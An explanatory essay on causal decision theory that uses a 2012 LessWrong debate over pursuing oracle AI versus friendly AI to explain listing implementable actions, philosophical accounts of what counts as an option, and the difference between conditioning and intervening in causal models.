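# How to compare actions by the outcomes they would cause

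## What is compared, and the 2012 exchange behind the example

An agent, meaning any person, organisation or machine that has to choose, can compare its possible actions by the outcomes they would cause. It estimates what would probably follow from each action and takes the one with the best prospects. The method draws on the study of causation in judging an action only by what it brings about, not by what merely tends to accompany it. It also requires the agent to compare only things it can carry out by deciding to. Starting a research project is an action in this sense, while a finished and successful project is a result that the agent may aim at but cannot guarantee.

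People easily switch from comparing actions to comparing results, and some careful people did so in a short 2012 argument on the internet forum LessWrong about which of two kinds of advanced AI to pursue. The choice makes a good running example because hardly anyone would claim they could create either kind just by deciding to.

### The two machines

A friendly AI acts on its own in the world and has goals that are good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term, described a machine in *Dreams of Friendliness* that predicts the consequences of its actions, weighs those its makers care about, and avoids plans they would want to rule out.

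Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI*. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined it as an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. They thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Yudkowsky thought a process much more powerful than its makers, and without their values, is very frightening even if all it "wants" is to answer questions.

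### The exchange

The argument took place in the comments under Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), the first in a series of posts on what people who worry about AI should do. Muehlhauser had listed some open questions, including how hard friendly AI is and how feasible an oracle would be. Stuart Armstrong, first author of the oracle paper and a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, responded to the list. He thought friendly AI was probably extraordinarily hard. His main disagreement with the Singularity Institute, which was then promoting friendly AI research, was that he did not expect a friendly AI to be "implementable on time". He wrote that other methods were "less likely to work, but more likely to be implementable", and he expected more from pursuing them.

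Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, objected to the logic but not the pessimism. He doubted that anyone at the institute thought friendly AI was likely to be ready in time. But he argued that what matters is whether a method succeeds, and asked how the other methods could be worth more if they were less likely to work.

Armstrong replied that he was separating the question of whether a project reaches its goal from the question of whether that goal works once reached. If "Nick and Eliezer" (evidently Bostrom and Yudkowsky) both agreed that some design was the way to build a friendly AI, he would expect it to work, but he did not think they were likely to agree. He thought they were more likely to agree on how to build a proper oracle, but that the oracle was less likely to end up safe. Nesov accepted that a project may well reach its stated goal, but he still could not see why that was interesting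 if the goal might turn out to be no good.

A third commenter, identified only as "anonymous", then answered on Armstrong's behalf in the notation of causal modelling. The commenter read Armstrong as comparing P(outcome | do(complete Oracle AI project)) with P(outcome | do(complete FAI)), where FAI means friendly AI, and as thinking the second was more concentrated on good futures. But the commenter added that completing a friendly AI is not an actionable procedure, so Armstrong had to consider the chance of completing one under each of the actions he could actually take.

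### Reaching the design, and the design being safe

Armstrong's first reply contains most of what Nesov needed. To succeed, a project must first reach its stated design, which this report calls completion, and the completed design must then prove safe. If c is the chance of completion and s is the chance that a completed machine is safe, the chance of getting a safe machine of the intended kind is c × s.

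When Armstrong called the other methods less likely to "work", he was talking about s, the chance that a completed project is safe. Nesov took "work" to mean that a project is both completed and safe, which has probability c × s. On Nesov's reading the objection is sound, because if all successes are equally good and all failures equally bad, a project with a lower c × s cannot be worth more. But a project can have a lower s and still have a higher c × s. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a completed friendly AI is three times as likely to be safe as a completed oracle. The oracle project is still more likely to succeed overall if it is more than three times as likely to be completed. Nobody in the thread estimated these ratios, so the argument there shows that Armstrong's position is coherent but leaves open whether it is true.

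The word "implementable" caused some of the confusion. In the exchange it describes a project, and it means roughly that the project is likely to reach completion. It is more useful as a description of actions, so from here on an implementable action is one that the agent can carry out by deciding to. Starting a friendly AI project is implementable in this sense for anyone with some money and a few willing researchers, even if Armstrong was right that the project would not finish in time.

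Nesov's second question still matters, though, because completing a project can do harm. A friendly AI project that runs out of time produces some papers and leaves the world exposed to whatever other people build, whereas an oracle project that completes an unsafe design leaves behind a dangerous machine. If s is low enough, a high c counts against a project. The product c × s doesn't reflect this because it treats all failures as equal. It also treats all successes as equal, although a safe oracle only gives answers, which people must then put to good use. Armstrong hoped that an oracle might help researchers build a friendly AI, or might at least persuade people to take the subject seriously. He also valued the chance to experiment, since the theory behind a friendly AI would have to be right without a test. Wei Dai, also in the thread, thought it a short step from an oracle to an AI that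 acts on its own with bad goals.

The anonymous commenter's answer works better here than a single probability of success, because it is about whole outcome distributions. An outcome distribution is the list of possible outcomes, each with its probability, given one action. The commenter's list had "Weirdtopia" at the good end, which is forum slang for a future that is good but would seem very odd to people today. A lifeless universe, eternal torture, a failed utopia and "Rainbows and Slow Death" were towards the bad end. According to the commenter, completing an oracle moves probability from Weirdtopia to the other outcomes.

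### What do() means

In this notation, P stands for probability and the upright bar means "given". A barometer can illustrate both the bar and the do(). Suppose somebody records a barometer's readings and any storms for 100 days (the figures are invented). The needle points low on 20 days, and a storm follows on 15 of them. Storms also come on 4 of the other days. The conditional probability of a storm given a low reading is the share of low-reading days that turn stormy, which is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. In general, P(A | B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B), as Christopher Hitchcock defines it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Here that is 0.15 divided by 0.20. Storms come on only 19 of the 100 days overall, so a low reading is strong evidence that one is coming.

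Now somebody pushes the needle to "low" by hand every morning for another 100 days of similar weather. The storms do not multiply. Falling air pressure produces both the low reading and the storm, while the needle has no effect on the sky, so about 19 of the days turn stormy, as before. The notation keeps the two situations apart:

P(storm | low reading) = 0.75

P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.19

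Conditioning, the first line, finds the probability of a storm among the cases in which the reading is low. Intervening, the second line, finds the probability of a storm if something from outside sets the reading, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving everything else to run as usual. (The general formula belongs with the choice between the two.)

Setting the barometer's dial by hand counts as an intervention only if the setting is independent of the air pressure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward points out that an experimenter might check the pressure first and then freely choose to set the dial to match it. Storms would still follow low readings, although the dial does nothing to cause them. An experimenter could make the setting independent by letting a randomising device pick the reading.

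The same caution applies to AI projects. News that somebody had completed a friendly AI (FAI) would be evidence about the world in which it happened. The researchers there might have been unusually careful or had plenty of time, and such a world might have turned out well even without the AI. When we evaluate do(complete FAI), we set aside those favorable conditions and count only what the completed AI would cause.

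### Why completion is not an option

The do() operator has no built-in limit on what it can set, which explains how sensible people can write do(complete FAI) without noticing anything odd. Woodward points out that the version due to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work made the notation familiar, involves no claim that anything exists, or could exist, that would do the setting. P(outcome | do(complete FAI)) is therefore a meaningful quantity. It describes what would follow if a completed friendly AI came into the world, but it isn't the outcome distribution of any action a person can choose. The restriction to implementable actions has to come from looking at what the agent is able to do.

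The anonymous commenter's important second step is to replace "complete a friendly AI" with the things Armstrong could do to support one. The distribution of outcomes still has a peak at the good futures, but the peak shrinks in proportion to the chance that those actions lead to completion. The rest of the probability goes to whatever happens if the project is never finished. As the commenter reads it, the claim that friendly AI is not worth pursuing because it is not implementable means that none of the available supporting actions has a reasonable chance of producing one.

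The commenter applied the test to only one side. A person can't complete an Oracle AI project just by deciding to, any more than they can complete FAI. Completing an oracle may be more likely, but it is also a result, and it has to be replaced with actions such as funding a team or publishing a design. The commenter half acknowledged this by supposing that Armstrong had some better strategy for supporting oracles, without naming one. Armstrong had described his strategy elsewhere in the thread. He wanted to push other people's dangerous projects towards becoming oracle projects, so that the first general AIs would be oracles, rather than build an oracle himself. The distribution of outcomes from such persuasion could be quite different from the distribution for a completed oracle, and nobody in the thread estimated it.

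### The sandwich

The anonymous commenter ends the answer by comparing eating a sandwich with building an interstellar society that uses wormholes for transport. Eating a sandwich is not as cool, the commenter wrote, but they would still choose it for lunch because "it's going to work and maybe be okay-ish".

The joke is an argument about expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Where a stands for an action, o for an outcome and U for utility, the sum over all the outcomes is

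EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Hitchcock gives this form under the name of causal expected utility, with the agent treating its own action as an intervention.

In an example with invented numbers, making a sandwich has a 95 per cent chance of producing a decent lunch, worth 1, and a 5 per cent chance of failing because the bread is mouldy, worth 0. Its expected utility is 0.95. The wormhole society would be worth 1,000,000, but having one is not an action a person can take at noon. The nearest available action is to spend the lunch hour working on wormholes. If that has a one in a billion chance of creating the society, and otherwise leaves the person hungry, worth 0, its expected utility is 0.001.

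The result depends heavily on the probability being one in a billion. If it were one in a hundred thousand, the hour on wormholes would have an expected utility of 10, more than the sandwich. Showing that a goal is unactionable therefore does not show that the agent should give it up. The agent replaces the goal in its list of options with an action that might lead to it, then multiplies the small probability of success by the large value of the goal. Defenders of friendly AI research could accept everything the commenter said about actionable procedures and still maintain that this product is large.

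The sandwich analogy also understates the danger of oracle AI. The worst outcome in the example is an inedible sandwich, whereas the commenter's own distribution of outcomes for a completed oracle included a lifeless universe. A large negative utility for that outcome can outweigh a good chance of something okay-ish. The analogy does capture the difference in feasibility between the two projects.

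### The procedure

In general, the agent first lists the actions it can carry out by deciding to, leaving out hoped-for results such as a completed machine. For each action, it considers what would happen if it took that action, including whether the project would be completed or fail and what other people would do next, and records the possible outcomes with their probabilities. It judges how good each outcome would be. Then it ranks the probability distributions by expected utility, or by a rule that requires less precise numbers, and takes the highest-ranked action.

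## Listing what the agent can actually do

The first step of the procedure is to list the actions the agent can carry out by deciding to. Philosophers have found this difficult because almost anything a person can decide to do can fail. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, John Pollock (2002) argued that the usual rule of maximising expected value gives sensible advice only about actions that cannot fail, and that there are no such actions. He called the hidden assumption that actions cannot fail "action omnipotence".

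### The bus strike

Pollock's example is a choice between going to a film and staying at home with a book. The agent would enjoy the film more, but can get there only by bus, and Pollock sets the chance that the drivers are on strike at 50 per cent. The values here are invented: 10 for seeing the film, 6 for an evening with the book and 0 for an evening wasted on a failed trip.

If the agent does go to the film, there was no strike to prevent it, so the usual rule gives the failed trip a weight of zero:

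EV(go to the film) = 1 × 10 = 10

EV(read at home) = 1 × 6 = 6

EV(try to go to the film) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

"Go to the film" scores higher than reading the book, while "try to go" scores lower. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the 10 is the value of an evening when the agent gets to the film, and the agent can't choose that outcome. With these values, setting out is better than reading only if the chance of a strike is below 40 per cent.

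Replacing conditioning with intervening doesn't help. If something sets "the agent goes to the film" to true, the agent sees the film, so P(sees the film | do(go to the film)) is also 1. Pollock notes that his problem is independent of the ones that led to causal decision theory, which judges options by what they would cause. The mistake is the same as in do(complete FAI), which also treats a result as an action.

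He says that practical decision analysts rewrite the problem as a choice between reading and trying to go, so that the uncertainty is about the action's consequences and not about the action itself. He asks whether this can ever be a complete solution, because trying might also fail.

### How Savage and Jeffrey represent acts

Pollock finds no support in the classic texts for the possible defense that the usual rule was never meant to cover actions like going to a film. In Leonard Savage's example, a cook with five good eggs in a bowl must decide whether to break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Richard Jeffrey's examples include taking red or white wine to a dinner party, which a guest can fail to do by dropping the bottle on the way.

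The two men represented acts differently. For Savage, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. In the film example there are two relevant states:

| | Buses running | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Try to go to the film | 10 | 0 |
| Read at home | 6 | 6 |

This layout gives some protection, since anyone who adds a row for "go to the film" has to fill in the "Strike" column and will probably notice the difficulty. But a row with 10 in both columns is still a function, so the definition of a function doesn't rule it out as a choice.

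Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, which can be true or false. To choose an act is to make its proposition true. This makes it easy to describe how acts and states bear on each other, but it also gives every proposition an expected utility, whether or not anybody can do anything about it. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, which has a very high expected utility but doesn't help anyone decide what to do today. Jeffrey did restrict acts to propositions that are within the agent's power to make true "if he pleases", and most of the later argument is about what that phrase should mean.

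### Looking for an action that cannot fail

Pollock calls an action infallible if the agent is certain to be able to try it and certain to succeed if they try. He then considers which actions might qualify.

The obvious place to start is with basic actions, which a person does without doing anything else in order to do them. A person makes coffee by filling the pot, and fills the pot by moving an arm, but usually just moves the arm. Whether a movement is basic depends on the occasion, because someone with a paralysed finger can still wiggle it with the other hand. Simple movements can also fail. Pollock imagines an offer of $10 for wiggling the left index finger in ten minutes' time, or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed and may or may not have recovered by then. If "wiggle the right finger" is an option, its outcome is $90 better however unlikely the recovery is.

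Pollock thinks it is a mistake to judge an action by the outcomes of deciding to do it, even though deciding looks safer because it happens in the head. He mentions a doubt about whether an addicted smoker can really decide to stop, but his main objection is that decisions have consequences of their own. If he decided to run for Congress, his wife might be angry and he might feel guilty, whereas if he actually ran, she might get excited about it and he might see that it was right. People also decide to go to the grocery store and then get distracted all afternoon. In his view, this lowers the expected value of deciding to go but has no bearing on whether they should go.

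The third candidate, trying, gives the right answer in the finger case. Trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 times the chance of success, so it is the better choice if that chance is above one in ten. Pollock once believed that a person can always try. In his counterexample, someone throws a wooden block into an incinerator and then asks you to paint it red. Once you have seen it burn, nothing you could do would count as trying to paint it. Your belief that the block burned is what prevents you from trying, so you still couldn't try if the burning were a trick and the block were safe. If the block had burned without your knowing, you could try, for example by switching on paint sprayers that you thought were pointing at it.

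Trying to do anything complicated means trying to carry out a plan, and when the time comes the agent may have no plan, no paint or no idea which block in the pile is the right one. Some time also always passes between choosing and acting, even if only seconds, and the agent may lose the ability to try during that time. This delay is just as much of a problem for willing, another candidate, if willing means a mental act that sets the body moving. For example, someone who resolves to will something in ten minutes may be asleep by then.

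Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, defend trying against part of this criticism. They argue that people can try to do things they believe to be impossible. Someone who is certain that a brick wall will stay up can still try to knock it down by pushing as hard as possible, perhaps to prove that it won't fall. A person asked to lift a rock while staying still may well reply that they don't know how to try. But most people who are asked to lift it using only their mind do try, by staring at the rock and scrunching up their faces. Holguín and Lederman conclude that the people who said they didn't know how to try just hadn't thought of a way. They also argue that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it, so an attempt to try can't fail in the way that an attempt to wiggle a finger can.

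If they are right, trying meets the condition that every attempt succeeds. But the agent must also be certain of being able to try, and a person can die or forget before the moment arrives.

### Scoring actions that may fail

Pollock finds no infallible actions, so he keeps ordinary ones on the list and changes how he scores them. He arrives at his formula by fixing problems in simpler formulas.

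When an attempt at an action might fail, the calculation should start from the expected value of trying, which includes the harm a failed attempt can do. Somebody who tries to lever a boulder out of the ground may pull a back muscle without moving it. Multiplying the value of the action by the chance of success leaves out that injury.

The agent may also turn out to be unable to try an action. In a war game, for instance, the enemy may destroy a plane before the player can attack with it. Multiplying the expected value of trying by the chance of being able to try is also a mistake, because it discounts value the agent would get anyway. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Action A would bring another $10, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that you will be able to try it. Action B would bring another $1 for certain. A is better, with an expected gain of $5 against $1, but multiplying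 gives 0.5 × $20 = $10 for A and $11 for B.

The remedy is to subtract what the agent would have got by doing none of the listed actions, and discount only the difference. That baseline has to assume that the agent is able to try. Pollock imagines somebody with no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill, who considers holding a $20 bill and turning it round. Only a winner can try this, so trying it goes with having $20, but the turning adds nothing. The full formula is

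expected-utility(A) = PROB(can-try-A) × [EV(try-A) − EV(nil/can-try-A)]

where "nil" means doing none of the listed actions and the slash means "given that". (Pollock keeps "expected value" for the usual average and uses "expected utility" for this score.) He proves that it ranks actions exactly as ordinary expected value ranks policies of the form "try to do A if you can try to do A". He calls these conditional policies, and he thinks that choosing an action always amounts to adopting one.

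Suppose that an evening of doing neither is worth 2, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent has lost the house keys and can't go to the film. The film then scores 0.8 × (5 − 2) = 2.4 and the book scores 1 × (6 − 2) = 4, so the book is still the better choice.

But an agent stuck at home without keys would presumably read the book, while the formula assumes that they do nothing. This difference can change which option is best. If the chance of a strike is only 35 per cent, trying to go is worth 6.5. The policy "try to go if you can, otherwise do nothing" is then worth 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.6, which is less than the 6 from simply reading the book. "Try to go if you can, otherwise read" is worth more, at 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.4. Pollock mentions policies with a second branch like this, but his formula doesn't include it. An agent with an obvious fallback should include it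 in the option.

### Counting only decisions

Hedden thinks that deciding was the right candidate after all. In his example, a hiker named Jane comes to a raging creek. She could in fact ford it, which would be best because it would save her a detour. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. If "ford the creek" is an option, and fording means getting to the other side, its expected utility leaves out everything that might happen if she tried and failed. So it ranks highest, and Jane ought to wade in. But Hedden finds it bizarre to call her irrational for turning back.

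He concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do. He adds that two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Jane might have a double with exactly her thoughts who, unlike Jane, would not make it across the river. If fording it were an option only for Jane, the two women ought to do different things, but neither could tell which of them she was.

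Hedden argues that only decisions can meet all these requirements. Jane can decide to ford the creek or to turn back, whatever the water would do to her. He doesn't commit to a theory of what people can decide, but his main illustration is Michael Bratman's, on which you can decide to do anything unless you believe you would fail to do it after deciding. On that theory, what an agent can decide depends only on her own mind. She has to predict whether she will stick to her decision.

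Pollock wanted to keep the effects of the decision itself out of the assessment, but Hedden sees them as a reason to prefer his own account. He describes a believer who wants to stay at home on Sunday and thinks that God punishes people for deciding to skip church, but not for sleeping through the alarm. "Stay at home" may look attractive if most of the believer's absences would be due to a faulty alarm clock, but the option the believer actually faces is "decide to stay at home", which looks terrible. Hedden's account is better if the aim is to compare what the agent would cause. A candidate can't run for Congress on purpose without deciding to, so a spouse's anger at the decision is one of the choice's effects. Forgotten groceries count too, since an agent who often fails to follow through should expect less from deciding.

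### Angels, imps and unseen buses

Cases that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous pose a problem for the requirement that people with the same thoughts have the same options. In these cases, a demon watches an agent and would step in if the agent were about to make a certain choice, but never has to. Hedden responds that the demands of rationality do not apply to someone whose decisions a demon controls in this way.

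Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies with the example of a man who has a guardian angel. The man has some savings and can apparently decide to invest them wisely, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. The angel cares about his health but not his finances, and would interfere only to stop the jump. The man buys the tickets and loses his money, and the angel does nothing. He has clearly chosen badly, so the demands of rationality apply to him. Yet jumping wasn't an option for him, because the angel would have stopped it, even though this fact had no effect on his thoughts. A man with the same thoughts but no angel would have had that option.

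Hedden later narrowed his exemption to cases where a demon blocks the option that looks best to the agent. Koon responds with a case where an imp blocks only the wise investment. The man would still be gravely irrational to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets.

Koon also has a more general argument. However safe you are, there could be someone with exactly your thoughts who is about to be hit by a bus. Making a decision takes time, and that person has no time left, so they have no options. If people with the same thoughts always had the same options, you would have no options either, and neither would anyone else. Koon keeps the requirement that agents be able to take their options and gives up the requirement that people with the same thoughts have the same options.

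Hedden's argument for restricting options to decisions depended on the requirement Koon rejects, so Koon counts bodily actions as options too. Each option specifies what the agent does over a short interval with every muscle and mental faculty under conscious control. "Ford the creek" is still too coarse to be an option, but Jane's options would include the various ways of stepping into the water. This makes the number of options enormous, as Koon concedes, though a full list of decisions would be about as long.

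### Descriptions that contain too much

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, shows that an agent can go wrong even about something as easy as eating a berry. You come across a bush and wonder whether to try the fruit. The berries are blueberries, but you think they might be poisonous tutsan berries. "Eat a blueberry" is something you can do. Some invented numbers show why it is a bad description of your choice. Say you are 90 per cent confident that they are blueberries, eating a blueberry is worth 5, eating a tutsan berry is worth −100 and eating nothing is worth 0:

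EU(eat a blueberry) = 1 × 5 = 5

EU(eat a berry from this bush) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −5.5

Leaving the bush alone is the better choice. The first description includes a fact you aren't sure of, and using it in the calculation means assuming that fact is true. "Go to the film" has the same fault because it assumes the buses are running.

Schwarz proposes three conditions on a list of options. Ability requires that, for each option, the agent can make a decision that would make it true. Cover requires that if the agent could make something true, choosing some option on the list would make it true. Maximality excludes any option that follows from another, so a list with "raise the left hand" shouldn't also have "raise a hand".

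None of these keeps "eat a blueberry" off the list. Schwarz therefore considers a further condition, that the agent could become certain that an option is true merely by choosing it. But if this means complete certainty, almost no option passes. You can't be completely certain that you will raise your arm, since your muscles might have stopped working a moment ago. Weakening the descriptions until the agent can be certain of them conflicts with Cover. An experienced marksman can hold a rifle in thousands of slightly different ways and adjusts his hold as the wind changes. Descriptions vague enough for him to be certain of are too vague to tell these ways apart. Listing his decisions instead doesn't solve the problem, because he doesn't decide on a precise set of forces in his joints under any description he would recognise.

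Jeffrey later suggested that an option might be a gamble. A robot that commands its motors to go left would have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2, because the floor may be slippery or a glass wall may block it. Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about this but asks where the probabilities come from, since they have to change when the robot learns that the floor is wet.

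Schwarz himself proposes adding "virtual" options to the model of the agent. Each inner state that can trigger the agent's behaviour gets a label, such as X, that doesn't describe a movement or anything else in the world. When the agent chooses X, it becomes certain only of X, and it learns from experience how likely it is to move left given X. The agent can be certain of a label without ruling out a wet floor, and there can be as many labels as there are things to choose between. He deals with demons less elegantly, by restricting the theory to agents in full control of their decisions.

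According to Schwarz, ordinary descriptions of actions usually do little harm in a decision table, because the possibilities they leave out wouldn't change the recommendation. For example, an agent can list "eat a berry from this bush" and ignore the chance of sudden paralysis. Where failure is a serious possibility, he suggests using "decide to eat a berry" instead.

### A test for an option list

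These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a list before calculating anything.

1. If the agent chose this entry now, could it fail to come true, often enough to affect the ranking? If so, replace it with an earlier step, and put the failure among the outcomes.
2. Does the description include a fact that the agent is unsure of and that matters to the result? If so, take the fact out and put it among the outcomes too.
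3. Could the agent take two of the entries together? If so, rewrite them as alternatives, with the combination as an entry of its own.
4. Is there something else the agent could do that might beat everything on the list?

The last question is easy to forget. In the bus example, the agent might be able to phone the bus company first, then go to the film if the buses are running and read if they aren't. That plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, more than either of the two actions compared so far.

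"Build a friendly AI" fails the first question because it names a result rather than an action. Its expected utility would leave out the cases where the project runs out of money or builds something else by mistake.

"Fund a friendly AI team" may be something the agent can actually do, depending on who is choosing. A donor with money in the bank and a willing team can do it almost just by deciding to. The head of a foundation whose board rejects half of all proposals can only propose the grant, much as a doctor can prescribe a drug but can't make the patient take it. The description can also assume too much. If the donor isn't sure that the team's work has much to do with friendly AI, the words "friendly AI team" treat an uncertain result as part of the action. "Pay this team's salaries for two years" is safer, because the usefulness of the work is then considered among the outcomes.

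"Decide to fund one" passes for almost any agent, but it is worth using only when decisions fail to lead to payment often enough to change the ranking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a payment to the team is worth 10, the best other use of the money is worth 7, and money left unspent is worth 0. If 95 per cent of the donor's decisions lead to payment, deciding to fund the team is worth 9.5, and the description "fund the team" would have given the same ranking. If only half do, it is worth 5 and the other use ranks higher. The ranking changes when the chance of payment falls below 70 per cent.

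Most of the disagreements between the philosophers would not change such a list. A donor can't cross out an option because of an angel she has never heard of, so the dispute about doubles doesn't affect what she writes down, though it does affect how others should judge her afterwards. "Sign the transfer" and "decide to sign the transfer" seldom differ enough to matter. She can also ignore differences that don't affect the value of the result, such as how she holds the pen.

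Whether to count the effects of deciding can matter a great deal. If a government decides to start an AI project and the news leaks, other countries may start their own projects even if the first one never begins. Pollock's formula covers what would follow from trying to run the project, so it leaves out a race that the decision alone set off. On Hedden's account, the race counts against the decision, as it should for an agent comparing what its choices would cause. The government's list should therefore contain the decision to start the project rather than the attempt to run it.

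The accounts also differ over actions that are unlikely to succeed. On Bratman's view, a person who believes that no friendly AI will be ready in time can't decide to finish one, so finishing one doesn't belong on the list. If Holguín and Lederman are right, the same person can still try to finish one, so trying stays on the list, with a small chance of a very large benefit. Armstrong was in roughly this position in 2012. The difficulty goes away if the entry describes an action that even a pessimist can decide to take, such as paying five researchers to work on the problem until the money runs out.

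## Choosing between conditioning and intervening

Once the agent has listed its options, it needs to know how probable each outcome is under each option. Conditioning and intervening can give very different probabilities. In the barometer and storm example, conditioning gave 0.75 and intervening gave 0.19.

In an example from *Causality* (Schenone, 2017), an economist called Alex can bet that a Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year. Alex might take the bet after observing that Kane got a college degree by his own will and ability, but refuse it after forcing him to get one. A degree that Kane chose to get is evidence of his ability, and ability raises earnings by itself. Alex learns nothing about Kane's ability by forcing him to get a degree, so the effect of the education is then the only reason to expect higher earnings.

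The classical theorems about rational choice do not distinguish conditioning from intervening. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, point out that these theorems use the probability of a consequence given an action, regardless of why the two are associated. The paper repeats Pearl's warning that someone who reasons only from such associations might stay away from the doctor to avoid a diagnosis.

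### A hundred laboratories

The choice between kinds of AI can go wrong in the same way. In this example, all the figures are invented. Half of AI laboratories are cautious. Each laboratory starts a project to build either an oracle or an AI that acts on its own (an "agent AI"). Cautious laboratories choose an oracle with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2. A project counts as safe if it does no serious damage, whether or not anyone completes it. In a cautious laboratory, the chance of safety is 0.7 for an oracle project and 0.6 for an agent AI project. In the others it is 0.3 and 0.2. A hundred laboratories would then look like this:

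| | Oracle projects | of which safe | Agent AI projects | of which safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious laboratories | 40 | 28 | 10 | 6 |
| Other laboratories | 10 | 3 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 31 | 50 | 14 |

Conditioning uses the bottom row:

P(safe | oracle) = 31/50 = 0.62

P(safe | agent AI) = 14/50 = 0.28

Oracles look more than twice as safe at least partly because cautious laboratories tend to choose them. Of the 50 laboratories that chose an oracle, 40 are cautious, compared with 10 of the 50 that chose an agent AI, and cautious laboratories do better with either machine. Caution is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

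### The causal graph and the formula for an intervention

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. No route along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing into it. The graph for the laboratories has three arrows:

caution → choice of machine

caution → safety

choice of machine → safety

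Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper that dates from 1994, treats each variable and its parents as a separate mechanism. The probability of any full combination of values is then a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For the laboratories this gives

P(caution, choice, safety) = P(caution) × P(choice | caution) × P(safety | caution, choice)

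For example, the probability that a laboratory is cautious, chooses an oracle and stays safe is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28, which matches the 28 in the table.

An intervention overrules the mechanism that normally sets the action and leaves the others alone. Suppose a regulator ordered every laboratory to build an oracle. Caution would no longer affect the choice, so the arrow from caution to choice disappears, and the factor P(choice | caution) disappears with it. The arrows out of the choice stay, because the machine still affects safety. What remains is

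P(caution, safety | do(oracle)) = P(caution) × P(safety | caution, oracle)

The general formula for an action a is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(a)) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), leaving out the factor for the action

The action is set to a wherever it is a parent of another variable, and any combination in which it has another value gets probability zero. Dividing the original product by P(a | parents of a) gives the same result, which is easy to check against the table. Of the cautious laboratories, 80 per cent chose an oracle, and 28 of those were safe. If all the cautious laboratories had chosen one, 28/0.8 = 35 would be safe. Of the other laboratories, 20 per cent chose an oracle and 3 of those were safe, so the same calculation gives 3/0.2 = 15. In total, 50 of the 100 laboratories would be safe.

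The formula requires a causal graph as well as the probabilities, since do() is undefined without one, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes. The same table could come from a world in which laboratories pick a machine at random and working on an oracle then makes them cautious. The arrow would then run from choice to caution instead, nothing would point into the choice, and there would be no factor to remove. Ordering a laboratory to build an oracle would give it a 0.62 chance of safety, the same as conditioning. Nobody could tell these two worlds apart from the table alone. They would need to know something about how laboratories work, such as whether the cautious ones were cautious before they chose.

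*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a common cause determines both the action and the outcome, and the action has no effect. If the common cause is present with probability p, the outcome is certain among those who take the action, but forcing somebody to take it leaves the probability of the outcome at p.

### Adjusting for a measured confounder

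To get the chance of safety alone, add up the formula over the levels of caution. For any action a, outcome y and confounder c, the adjustment formula is

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, c) × P(c)

with the sum running over the values of c. For the laboratories:

P(safe | do(oracle)) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50

P(safe | do(agent AI)) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

Conditioning uses the same chances of safety but weights them by P(c | a), the share of cautious laboratories among those that took the action:

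P(safe | oracle) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

P(safe | agent AI) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28

Choosing an oracle therefore raises the chance of safety by 0.10. The other 0.24 of the apparent advantage comes from the kind of laboratory that tends to choose one.

Oracles score higher on both calculations, so a laboratory that cared only about safety would choose correctly either way. But suppose an agent AI would also bring benefits that the laboratory values as much as an extra 0.2 in the chance of safety. The oracle still scores higher with conditioning, at 0.62 against 0.48, but the agent AI scores higher with intervening, at 0.60 against 0.50. Any extra benefit between 0.10 and 0.34 would produce the same disagreement. A laboratory could mistakenly condition instead of intervening by relying on a prediction market that reports conditional probabilities, and an artificial agent could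 do so after learning from records of other people's choices.

The adjustment formula works only with what the statistician Philip Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, calls a "sufficient covariate". Its value must be settled before the action, so that the action can't affect it. If oracle projects attract careful staff after they start, adjusting for the staff's carefulness would hide part of the benefit of choosing an oracle. The covariate must also account for everything that links the choice to the outcome apart from the action's own effect. If rich laboratories favour oracles and also have better safety teams, c has to include money as well as caution.

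The record must also include some cases of each kind. If every cautious laboratory had chosen an oracle, the table would not show how a cautious laboratory does with an agent AI.

### A laboratory that knows it is cautious

The figures 0.50 and 0.40 are right for a laboratory that has no information about whether it is cautious. Most laboratories have some, and one that knows it is cautious should use the top row of the table and compare 0.7 with 0.6.

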